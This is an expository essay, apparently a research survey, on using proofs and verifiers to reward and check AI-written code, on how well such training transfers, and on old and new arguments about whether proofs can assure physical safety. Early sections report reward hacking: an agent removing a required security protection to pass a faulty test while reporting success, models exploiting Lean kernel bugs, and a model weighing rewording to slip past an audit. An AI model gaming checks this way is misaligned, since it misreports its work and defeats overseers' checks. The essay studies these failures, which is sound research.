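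Other tasks are impossible by accident. Biyani and Dvijotham's system, SpecGuard, looks for coding tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. In one such task, the description required the agent to keep a security protection, but a faulty test passed only if the protection was removed. The agent removed it to pass the test and reported that all tests passed.

SpecGuard uses three language-model agents. The first reads the description and the code and writes a Lean function that computes the intended result. It isn't shown the tests, because it could copy their mistakes. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging them, and the third connects each test's inputs to the function. Lean then evaluates the function. If the result differs from a test's expected output, Lean's kernel certifies the mismatch, and any program that agrees with the function must fail that test.

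With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 57.0% of the contradictory tasks, most of them with a certificate. It reached no verdict on 34.9% and wrongly cleared 8.1%, compared with 39.8% wrongly cleared by a language model that judged the tasks directly. But SpecGuard raised false alarms on 6.0% of sound tasks, against 2.3% for the judge. If 5% of the tasks in a collection were contradictory, only about a third of SpecGuard's alarms would be right, so a person would have to check them. In a sample of 99 wrong verdicts, 69% came from the connecting step and none from Lean's proof checking.

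Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts from software projects. SpecGuard detected nine, eight of them with certificates, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other 12. It isn't designed to find tasks whose contracts are too weak. For example, a correct program for Cowbell Packing satisfies both the description and the contract, so there is no contradiction to prove.

### Making shortcuts unprofitable

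Shortcuts spread during training because they earn as much reward as honest work. If an audit detects them and lowers their reward, the same training removes them. Under Ma and colleagues' penalties, a lone submission with an unchecked assumption would have to escape the audit more than half the time to earn more, on average, than an honest partial proof with a reward of 0.6. By the end of their code-generation training on Python projects, only 0.4% of submissions failed the audit.

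Partial credit also helps, because when no honest attempt solves a task, the model can learn from partial progress and not only from false passes. But it doesn't lower the reward for an undetected shortcut, so a complete false proof still gets more reward than a partial honest one.

A sound verifier also leaves fewer openings than a set of tests. A program can pass tests by storing the expected answers, but that doesn't help it satisfy a contract that covers every input. The remaining openings are weak specifications, bugs in the checker and commands that skip a proof, and people can inspect each of these. In Helff and colleagues' second training run, the shortcuts didn't develop when the check excluded them, which is good evidence for this side of the argument.

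However, a shortcut that is missing from an audit's list of forbidden commands earns the full reward every time, no matter how large the penalty for the listed ones. In one episode logged by Ma and colleagues, the language model had just lost points for an unchecked assumption, and it then produced text about whether different wording would get past the audit. A single gap in a proof checker can also yield more reward than many gaps in tests. A weak contract helps with only one task, while a kernel bug like the one behind the false Collatz disproof can be used to prove any theorem, which makes it the most reusable shortcut a language model could find.

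In the Lean discussion, Rute doubted that such bugs have to keep appearing, since the code that people must trust could be small and heavily inspected, with other proof assistants as a further check. Rute proposed using a fast check for training and a more thorough one periodically during training and on final results. The thorough check would eventually expose a fault in the fast one, but until then training could reinforce exploiting it. GasStationManager replied that some users need to trust the compiler too, and that no one would tell developers when a language model had broken the checker.

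### A bet on Lean

In 2026, two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof would fool experts within a year. To qualify, the proof must pass the comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for suspicious proofs. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also examine and discuss it, and take at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. Either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean would count.

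The specialist who bet that this would happen, who has a background in security, argues that companies will train heavily on Lean because it is the most attractive source of automatic rewards, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces language models that cheat. OpenAI has reported several kernel bugs to Lean's developers, but outsiders don't know whether anyone searched for them deliberately or whether some were discovered because models exploited them in training. Exploits can also be very hard to see. For example, some attacks use the physics of memory chips, which no proof about a program takes into account.

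The other specialist writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, and also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating. The bet against is based on the Lean community's ability to inspect a suspicious proof. The comparator exports a proof as plain data, which people can examine in several ways without running any of its code. A trick that gets past the kernel often fails when inspected another way. For example, the faulty data type in the Collatz disproof causes an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source. Code that interferes with Lean's normal processing also has to use a few distinctive commands, which are easy to search for. This specialist worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and admits to having thought less about wrongly stated theorems.

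Both expect language models to find and use bugs in Lean, but they disagree about how soon experts would notice. Experts read a supposed proof of a famous conjecture within hours, but nobody reads most of the proofs in a training run. A model could therefore keep earning rewards for weeks by using a bug that experts would find in an afternoon.

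## What training carries over to new tasks, languages and machines

A shortcut that passes one checker often fails another, so testing a language model outside its training setup helps show what it has learned. But researchers who say that formal training "generalises" can mean any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What improves | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
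| Task transfer | More outputs pass on new tasks, with the same environment model and checker | Test tasks with no near-copies in the training set |
| Checker transfer | More outputs pass with a different environment model or checker | A change that goes beyond new names for old propositions |
| Requirement transfer | The real system does more of what people want | A measure that is independent of the reward and the specification |

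Task transfer and checker transfer are both measured by counting the programs that pass a formal check, so a language model could improve on both and still write programs that nobody wants.

### New tasks and new environment models

There is good evidence that training a model to write verified code carries over to new tasks. Ma and colleagues split SWE-Proof into training and test tasks mostly by software project. Of the 109 test tasks for code generation, 62 came from projects not in the training set, and the trained model wrote a verified program for all 62.

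A new environment model can be much harder. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) on planning problems from ten domains, such as loading a ferry or stacking blocks. Each domain is an environment model that lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. A program called VAL checks whether every step of a plan is allowed and whether the plan reaches its goal.

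After one round of supervised training, 51.9% of the language model's plans were valid. Training with the plan validator VAL's result as the reward raised this to 78.1% on 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains. The model produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two other domains. Versions trained only on example plans also scored zero there, so the reward did not cause this failure.

The failed plans seldom broke the rules about when an action is allowed. Most looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The language model had carried over some ability to avoid forbidden actions, but not the ability to finish a task. Belcamino and colleagues caution that a larger language model or more training domains might change the result.

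### Rules for other robots

Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on programs for an outdoor robot, then asked it to write programs for two other robots. An indoor robot had to fetch a backpack, and a robot dog had to find a target and send a signal. They sampled 20 programs per task before and after fine-tuning, and the probability of satisfying the rules rose by an average of 30%.

| Robot | Rules |
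|---|---|
| Outdoor robot (training) | G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity) |
| | G(car → X ¬publish velocity) |
| | G(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → X ¬stop) |
| Indoor robot | G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask) |
| Robot dog | G(person → X ¬navigate) |
| | G(¬person ∧ target → X ¬navigate) |
| | G(¬target → X ¬signal) |

Six of the seven rules have the form "if x, then next not y", and the backpack rule differs only in that it applies immediately. The dog's first rule is the outdoor robot's pedestrian rule with new names. A language model that learned to check its surroundings before each action would do well on all seven. That habit is useful, but the rules are a narrow test of checker transfer.

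A program that takes no action satisfies all seven rules, so a robot dog that never looks for the target can score as well as a careful one. The scores also come from a model checker, not from trials with the robots.

One of the training rules appears to be wrong. As printed, it forbids the robot to stop when there is a stop sign and no pedestrian or car. Yang and colleagues probably meant to forbid stopping without a reason. If the model checker used the printed version, the fine-tuning favoured programs that ignore stop signs on empty roads.

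The sample is also small. If training had no effect, a difference as large as 12 versus 18 compliant programs out of 20 (30 percentage points) would still occur by chance about one time in 15. The paper is also inconsistent about which rules were used in training. The text lists the three outdoor rules, while a figure caption adds the backpack rule. If the caption is right, only the robot dog's rules were absent from training.

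Yang and colleagues conclude that their fine-tuning helps with any robot system, but two tasks are far too few to support that. They also compared the fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on robot programs that no checker had selected might have produced the same behavior.

### A new language and verifier

Ma and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They evaluated their largest language model, with 35 billion parameters, on three sets of tasks that they had kept out of training. All three come from HumanEval, a standard collection of short programming problems, but each uses a different verifier: Dafny, Nagini (for Python) or Verus (for Rust). The version tested on the Dafny and Verus tasks had trained only on Dafny, while the version tested on the Nagini tasks had trained on SWE-Proof, which also uses Nagini.

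| Verifier and task | Number of tasks | Verified before | Verified after | Episodes without a submission before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, annotation repair | 110 | 54.5% | 70.0% | 8.2% |
| Dafny, code generation | 131 | 67.9% | 92.4% | 8.4% |
| Nagini, annotation repair | 77 | 23.1% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| Nagini, code generation | 90 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 11.0% |
| Verus, annotation repair | 84 | 9.5% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
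| Verus, code generation | 93 | 17.2% | 36.6% | 2.2% |

The Dafny and Nagini rows are evidence of transfer to new tasks, since training used the same verifier. Only the Verus rows test a new language and a new verifier. The Verus code generation result is equivalent to a rise from 16 verified programs to 34, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The rise for annotation repair, from 8 to 11, could easily be due to chance.

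Part of the gains may come simply from learning to submit an answer. The last column shows that before training, the language model sometimes used up its turns without submitting anything, and after training it always submitted. Even if every episode without a submission would otherwise have succeeded, learning to submit would account for at most 11.0 of the 13.7 points gained on Nagini code generation. The same calculation gives at most 2.2 of the 19.4 points gained on Verus code generation, so most of that gain must have another source.

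The language model still struggled with Verus. In code generation, the share of its turns with no usable action rose from 51.0% to 70.4%, and it reached the turn limit in 91% of episodes. Ma and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar syntax. The usable programs it did produce passed much more often than before.

Verus also works much like Dafny, so the experiment is evidence of transfer between verifiers of this type, but it provides little evidence about transfer to a proof assistant like Lean or a model checker for driving plans.

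### Proofs and repository patches

The best-known evidence for requirement transfer comes from software repair. Ma and colleagues gave a language model a report of a fault in a real Python project and asked for a verified Nagini program with the required behaviour and a patch to the project's own code. They then graded the patch with the project's tests, which the model never saw. Over training, the number of test issues that the patches resolved rose from 65 of 109 (59.6%) to 79 (72.5%).

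The verifier checks a separate program, not the patch itself. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, gives an example from the plotting library matplotlib. Some histograms were cut off because the library calculated their boundaries from a simplified set of points. The specification requires a box that contains every point and touches the outermost ones. A short verified program loops through the points and widens the box as needed, with axioms describing the existing functions it calls. The patch is a separate edit to matplotlib's own code.

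A proof about the small program therefore applies to the patch only if the axioms are true and the program and the patch behave the same way. When building the benchmark, Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested each reference program against the repaired project on at least 100,000 generated inputs and had language models look for differences. The training reward for patches included no such comparison. It added a score for the proof to a score for the patch, and the two scores could come from different submissions, so an agent could prove one solution and install another.

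The reward for the patch also came from tests. It was the fraction of failing tests that the patch fixed, minus the fraction of passing tests that it broke, plus 3.0 for a complete repair. A perfect patch earned 4.0 and a perfect proof 3.0. The tests for the 109 issues were new to the agent, but tests of the same kind had guided its training. The increase from 59.6% to 72.5% therefore reflects both formal and test rewards, and the starting figure already reflects training with the formal reward.

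A second run left out the helper, the separate language model that rewrites proof annotations. The number of verified programs and the number of resolved issues then moved apart:

| Run, out of 109 issues | Verified, first → last | Resolved, first → last | Verified but unresolved, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| With helper | 83 → 95 | 65 → 79 | 18 → 16 |
| Without helper | 92 → 98 | 68 → 69 | 24 → 29 |

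The last column gives the smallest overlap the totals allow. By the end of the run without the helper, at least 29 issues had a verified program but a patch that failed the tests. That run had more verified programs but fewer resolved issues than the run with the helper, so more proofs did not reliably bring better patches. Perhaps the helper left the agent more turns to work on the repository. Some of the difference may also be chance, since there was only one run of each type.

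To isolate the effect of the formal reward, researchers would need four runs from the same untrained language model: one with a reward for passing tests, one with a reward for proofs, one with both, and one with neither. Comparing the tests-only run with the run that uses both would show what the proof reward adds to the patches. Each run would need the same specification in its prompt, the same amount of computation, and several repetitions.

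The specification has to be the same because it is informative by itself. Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, without any training. Unaided, the model resolved 85.0% of 500 issues. It resolved between 94.0% and 96.2% with a correct formal specification and a verifier, depending on the verifier, and 97.8% with the specification in structured English and no verifier. On this measure, the information in the specification explains the gain without any need for a proof.

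When Opus 4.8 had to write its own formal specification and verify a program against it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6% of issues, about the same as it did unaided. Language models that audited the specifications found that they often covered only part of the required behaviour. About half of the specifications failed the audit even when the issue was resolved.

### What withheld tests miss

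A patch that fails a withheld test probably has a fault, provided the test is right. Passing is weaker evidence that the patch is correct, even though the agent couldn't fit its code to tests it never saw.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues measured this weakness with the patches from the unaided Opus 4.8. For each patch that passed, an auditor tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the project's own repair would pass. It succeeded for 134 of the 425 patches, or 31.5%. The paper reports this as 26.8% of passing patches, but that is the share of all 500 issues. Some of these differences might be harmless, since a project's repair can include choices that the issue report left open. The auditor could also have missed real faults.

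Short programs have the same problem. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took solutions that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and submitted them to the website LeetCode. LeetCode's larger test sets found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

The tests in SWE-Proof are not fully independent of its specifications either. The agents that wrote the specifications could see the tests, and they strengthened any specification that a program could satisfy while failing a test. This should make proofs and tests agree more often than if separate people had written them. Even so, at least 16 verified programs in the more successful training run came with patches that failed the tests. An audit of the patches from before and after that run would show whether the gain of 14 issues holds under stricter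 testing.

### How often proofs and tests disagree

Patches and proofs can disagree because they concern different code. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by running tests on the verified programs. In their own system, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a Dafny specification, a program and a proof, and Dafny translates the verified program into Rust. The system also runs the examples in the problem description and requires a postcondition that refers to the separate specification. They then reproduced an older system, also with Opus 4.7, that produces Python and usually writes no postcondition.

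| System and benchmark | Verified and tested | Failed tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust system, MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 | 11.5% |
| Rust system, VeriContest (LeetCode problems) | 1,545 | 229 | 14.8% |
| Python system, HumanEval | 1,625 | 106 | 6.5% |
| Python system, LeetCodeDataset | 2,208 | 763 | 34.6% |
| Python system, LiveCodeBench | 9,448 | 3,629 | 38.4% |

Fewer than 11% of the accepted programs in the Python system had any postcondition, so the Dafny verifier mostly checked that they would terminate and avoid certain errors. A high failure rate is unsurprising when so little is checked. The Rust figures are more troubling because those programs had specifications that were meant to describe the task. The two systems solved different problems, though, so the table doesn't show how much the specifications helped.

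The Rust failures could come from a weak specification, the translation from Dafny, the code that passes inputs to the program, a time limit or a faulty test. Vempaty and colleagues don't report how many failures came from each cause.

The rate of disagreement also depends on the tests, so a low rate may just mean that the tests are easy. On HumanEval, 6.5% of the Python system's 1,625 programs failed the standard tests. With HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same problems, 355 of those programs failed, or 21.8%.

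A verified program can pass its tests even when its specification is faulty. Of the 1,545 verified programs for VeriContest, 1,316 passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then applied the benchmark's checks on the specifications. One check runs the postcondition as a program to see whether it accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) takes the wrong answers from a separate set of altered test cases. Only 535 of the 1,316 programs passed all the checks. The other 781 gave the right answers in the tests, but their proofs didn't establish everything the task required.

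Proofs and tests also disagree when a checker rejects a correct program because nobody has supplied a proof. In *VeriContest* (2026), the best language model wrote correct code for 97.51% of problems. When given correct code and a correct specification, it produced an acceptable proof only 13.82% of the time. A formal filter would have discarded most of its correct programs, and a pass-or-fail reward would have treated them the same as wrong ones. Newer language models may need fewer attempts, but a filter's pass rate will still measure skill at both proof and programming.

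Training can widen the gap between how often specifications verify and how well they reject wrong answers. When Huang and colleagues rewarded a language model for writing specifications at least as strong as a reference, the share that verified rose from 5.4% to 7.8%, but its specifications rejected slightly fewer wrong answers than before. The reward did not use these wrong answers, so they were an independent measure.

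The run that used wrong answers in its reward also improved on a measure it had not trained on. The share of its specifications that were at least as strong as the reference rose from 2.9% to 5.9%, compared with 3.0% for the run trained on that comparison. Both rates are low, but the improvement is evidence that the language model had learned to write stronger specifications and had not just adapted to one type of test.

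## Whether proofs can give assurance about the physical world

In the experiments on transfer, researchers tested whether verified programs did what people wanted. Critics of program verification have argued since the 1980s that some such testing is unavoidable, because a proof can't establish what a physical machine will do or encounter.

### Models and the world

On 5 October 1960, an American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat dismissed the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York.

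Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not thought of the moon, so their specification would have left it out too, and the program could have satisfied that specification while reporting an attack.

Smith argues that a proof shows only that a program agrees with its specification. Both are written in terms of the same model, so the proof doesn't establish whether that model matches the world. Smith wanted to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Simulation leaves the same gap because engineers also build the simulator from a model.

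One of Smith's examples is a traffic light that detects waiting vehicles by their metal and often misses bicycles, which contain too little of it. Nearly 40 years later, none of the ten driving propositions in the 2023 experiments referred to cyclists either.

In another example, a program has to factor a number C, and its specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer rules out 1, and a new version returns −1 and −14. Both versions provably meet their specifications, but neither does what the programmer wanted.

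Smith also wrote that no theory existed of how models relate to the world. That is less true now, since the trace inclusion theorem gives a relation between a system and its model that is sufficient for a verdict about the model to hold for the system. But Smith's main point still holds, because the theorem can't establish that a particular street or radar station has that relation to its model.

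### Programs and physical machines

Smith's objection concerns the coverage and specification premises. James Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) attacked the premise about the code and hardware around a proof. Fetzer accepted that people can verify an algorithm by deduction, because it is a logical structure, but he held that a program is a causal model of that structure. Whether a chip carries out its instructions correctly is an empirical matter. Engineers can describe the chip mathematically and extend the proof to that description, but they still need evidence that the real chip matches it. Fetzer concluded that no method could guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability, even in theory.

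Fetzer stated a more moderate position in a newsgroup post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990). He wrote that proofs provide relative, inconclusive evidence of how software will perform, and that they should be one of several ways to assess it. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with Fetzer, agreed with almost all of this. Fetzer thought a formal assessment alone might be enough for a video game, but Martin doubted it because players care about how a game feels to use.

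Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, replied that nothing gives an absolute guarantee, and testing certainly doesn't. A proof does let a programmer conclude that the code has no simple coding errors. Johnson also argued that verification makes software more reliable but doesn't measure how reliable it is.

The same defence applies to engineering in general, because engineers always reason through models. A bridge designer, for example, calculates with idealised beams and loads. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers learned from the theory which loads and materials to check, even though it never proved that a real bridge would stand.

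Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that a proof about a security system typically assumes that nobody can break the encryption. Someone has to deal with every such assumption, though not necessarily by proving it. On this view, a proof moves doubt from the whole program to a list of stated assumptions that people can examine separately.

Listing a proof's assumptions so that people can examine them is a good reply to Fetzer, because engineers know that chips can fail and can test them. It is a weaker reply to Smith, because nobody at Thule would have thought to list "the moon does not reflect radar" as an assumption, so nobody would have examined it.

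### A guarantee with a probability

Dalrymple and colleagues revived the dispute by proposing *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches with three components. A *world model*, called an environment model above, describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

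| Component | Level 1 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | None, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
| Specification | People's intuitive judgments | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts (4) | Everything people might want in every context (7) |
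| Verifier | Improvised tests | Fuzzing guided by the system's internal states (5) | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

On each scale, level 0 means the component is missing. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which can at least quantify how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked after a finite time. A formal proof is at level 9 or 10.

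World models at level 4 are formally verified simplifications of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues place adequate hand-built models at level 4 or 5. But the reversed traffic light was also written by hand, so building a model by hand doesn't show that it is adequate.

A guarantee can account for uncertainty about the world model. In a simple example from the paper, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proved specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The earlier bound for nearly correct environment models uses the same calculation.

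Suppose a braking controller makes ten decisions a second for 10,000 hours, or 360 million in all. A 99% chance of no violation requires ε to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. To support that figure with 95% confidence by observation alone, engineers would need about three million hours without an error in the world model. Testing the car directly for violations would take just as long, since 300 runs of 10,000 hours without a violation would support the same claim.

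Under this formula, a proof reduces the amount of testing only if engineers have other reasons to believe ε is small. They might have measured the same brakes in many other cars, or made the world model conservative enough to include conditions they have never observed. The proof establishes what follows from the exponent, but ε remains an empirical estimate, as Fetzer would have expected.

### How much of the world needs a model

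Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such guarantees are out of reach for the most serious threats from AI. Dickson draws a comparison with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal faults. By one analysis, software and programming errors account for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. The tool didn't address the other 80%, which includes the physical landing.

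Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require a physical simulation of a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

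One critic of Dickson's essay objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something much narrower, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a body. This would be useful, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. Dickson also quotes a broader aim from their paper, to keep the risk of harmful applications below a stated bound, and checking orders against a list can't show that the risk is that low.

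Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. A formal filter could then screen designs from an untrusted AI. Omohundro also argued that the fundamental laws governing everyday life are already known, and that engineering disciplines have precise models grounded in them.

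Another commenter answered that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws. They use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and correct them with measurements. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict the details of how water freezes under pressure. Both claims can be true because the laws can be complete even if nobody can calculate their consequences, but a guarantee depends on that calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even with a perfect theory of physics, one would need further facts about human cells to tell whether a molecule is toxic.

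They have three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This works for known uncertainties, but the moon at Thule was not one.
- An AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the specification should exclude.
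- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is the engineers' defence from the 1980s, and it is sound as far as it goes. It shows that other methods share the problem, not that a guarantee solves it.

Dickson also expected AI to help more with proofs than with models of the world. That was too pessimistic for software, since coding agents can now correct their models of a program against recordings. But unlike a patient or a society, software can easily record its own steps and repeat them on demand.

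Even an accurate proof may not apply to the machine someone is using. Dickson points out that someone would have to inspect the hardware for defects and hidden changes, which a person using a chatbot over the internet can't do. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds is similarly sceptical that proofs can give assurance about biology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

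### What people can specify

A world model doesn't help if nobody can write down what should happen in it. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a company that verifies software under contract, distinguishes tasks that are expensive from tasks that nobody knows how to start. With enough money, mathematicians could verify GCC, a large and widely used compiler, because researchers already know what a compiler should do, but they could not verify a web browser because nobody has a precise account of what a browser is.

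According to Galois, useful formal specifications tend to be mathematically simple, easy to reason about, and stable when the system changes. The system has a clear boundary with its surroundings, and designers and users agree on what should happen there. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) fit this description and are the main successes of formal verification. Smith expected models to work best in similar areas, such as warehouse inventories, where people have already defined the relevant objects and relationships.

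PDF is a poor fit for formal specification, even though it has a published standard and many implementations. Users blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader repairs faulty documents, each in a slightly different way. Galois spent several years writing a formal specification of PDF, but it doesn't describe what existing readers do or settle what they should do.

Galois predicts in an article that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify compilers and microkernels and then get stuck. This seems right for complete specifications, but the article acknowledges that partial ones are often still available. For example, Rust's compiler rules out memory errors in ordinary Rust programs without a description of what each program is meant to do.

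Partial specifications work best when they concern the system itself. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives the example of a program that must not trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. Even if the program's own behaviour is fully specified and proved, a sequence of ordinary requests could crash the server. To rule this out, the verifier would need a description of every server the program might contact, including bugs that nobody has found. A specification such as "do no harm" has the same problem, but "do not leak this key" avoids it because it concerns the system itself.

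Verification also has theoretical limits. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of an AI system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Many practical verification problems are at least as hard in the worst case, yet solvers still handle large examples of them. Designing systems to be verifiable is a reasonable response to that limit, but it doesn't supply a missing specification.

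### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme based on these ideas since 2024, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical areas with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

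ARIA has changed the plan considerably. It stopped a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because, as Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were likely to acquire the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to its verification tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor.

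By late November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme had a budget of £59 million, and its web page listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Energy grids and clinical trials remain among its possible applications, and the first cyber-physical projects are continuing to their planned end.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason implies that physical modelling failed. But without the second round, the programme will provide less evidence about whether such guarantees work for physical systems.

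Cybersecurity suits formal methods better. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals defines "pure cyber" attacks as those that work only by sending data to a system, and argues that people can in principle describe all the ways such an attack could succeed. The definition excludes deception of staff, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use. By ARIA's estimate, pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so other defences would still be needed against the attacks that cause most of the cost.

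ARIA also acknowledges in the call that a specification can be incomplete, the description of possible attackers can omit real attacks, and the trusted base can contain false assumptions. It therefore planned eight-week cycles in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders review the results in the last week. This approach is close to the position Fetzer accepted in 1990, that proof is one method among several.

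Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Ammann also lists Dickson's problem of matching a proof to the actual system as unsolved.

### A sorting routine

The positions are easiest to compare on specific requirements. The specification for a sorting routine is short. Each item in the output must be no larger than the next, and the output must contain exactly the items in the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a routine that always returned an empty list would pass.

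Even here, the two conditions may omit something users want. A user who sorts orders by date and then by customer may expect each customer's orders to stay in date order, but the second sort can rearrange them unless a third condition forbids it.

The proof covers every input, so it needs no model of the outside world. Smith's objection is weak once people agree on the conditions. Fetzer's objection still applies, because a memory fault can corrupt the list, but engineers can measure how often these faults happen and add error correction.

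### A braking controller

A car that travels at speed v, starts braking after a delay t and slows at a constant rate b needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2b)

to stop. A controller can provably avoid hitting a stationary obstacle if it always keeps at least that distance clear. At 20 metres per second with a half-second delay, the distance is 35 metres if b is 8 metres per second squared. If a wet road halves b, it is 60 metres, and on ice, with b at 1, it is 210 metres.

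As its defenders say, the proof here reduces a broad worry about crashes to a few quantities that engineers can measure: grip, delay, speed and distance. They could always assume the grip of ice, but then the car would need 210 metres of clear road even on a dry day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking such assumptions with runtime monitors and adding a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules.

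People are harder to include. Dalrymple and colleagues propose allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting one. If the set includes moving at 2 metres per second in any direction, a pedestrian a metre from the car's path could enter it within half a second, before the car has begun to brake. To satisfy the rule, the car would have to slow almost to a stop beside every busy pavement. If the set excludes sudden steps into the road, the car can drive normally, but the proof no longer covers those steps. Choosing the set therefore requires a judgement about how much risk to accept, which can't be settled by proof.

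### "Do not harm the patient"

In the 1990 discussion, Johnson used a radiation machine that had killed patients as an example of where proof would help. The program could turn on the beam only through a single routine, which would reject any power above a fixed limit. A programmer could then know that the software would never request a fatal power.

Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the Therac-25 radiation machine, corrected the account. The machine had released the correct radiation, but the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient was not in place. Johnson's rule would have held during the overdose. A better rule would require the filter to be in place whenever the beam is on, and a sensor could check that. Leveson blamed poor programming for the accidents, but in a later column that egdaylight quotes, she attributed nearly all accidents involving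 software to unsafe requirements.

Both rules are much narrower than "do not harm the patient". Radiation therapy damages healthy tissue even when it goes well, so a literal ban on harm would forbid the treatment. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That makes more sense for medicine, but it requires a model of what would happen with and without treatment, and a decision about which outcomes count as harm.

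Smith's example of drug treatment shows how much depends on the model. A program might assume that patients absorb a drug in proportion to their weight or their body surface area. If one patient weighs twice as much as another and has the same shape, the first assumption doubles the dose, while the second multiplies it by about 1.6. A verifier can prove that a pump follows either rule exactly, but doctors need measurements from patients to find out which rule is safer. Even a rule that is right on average can be wrong for someone with failing kidneys.
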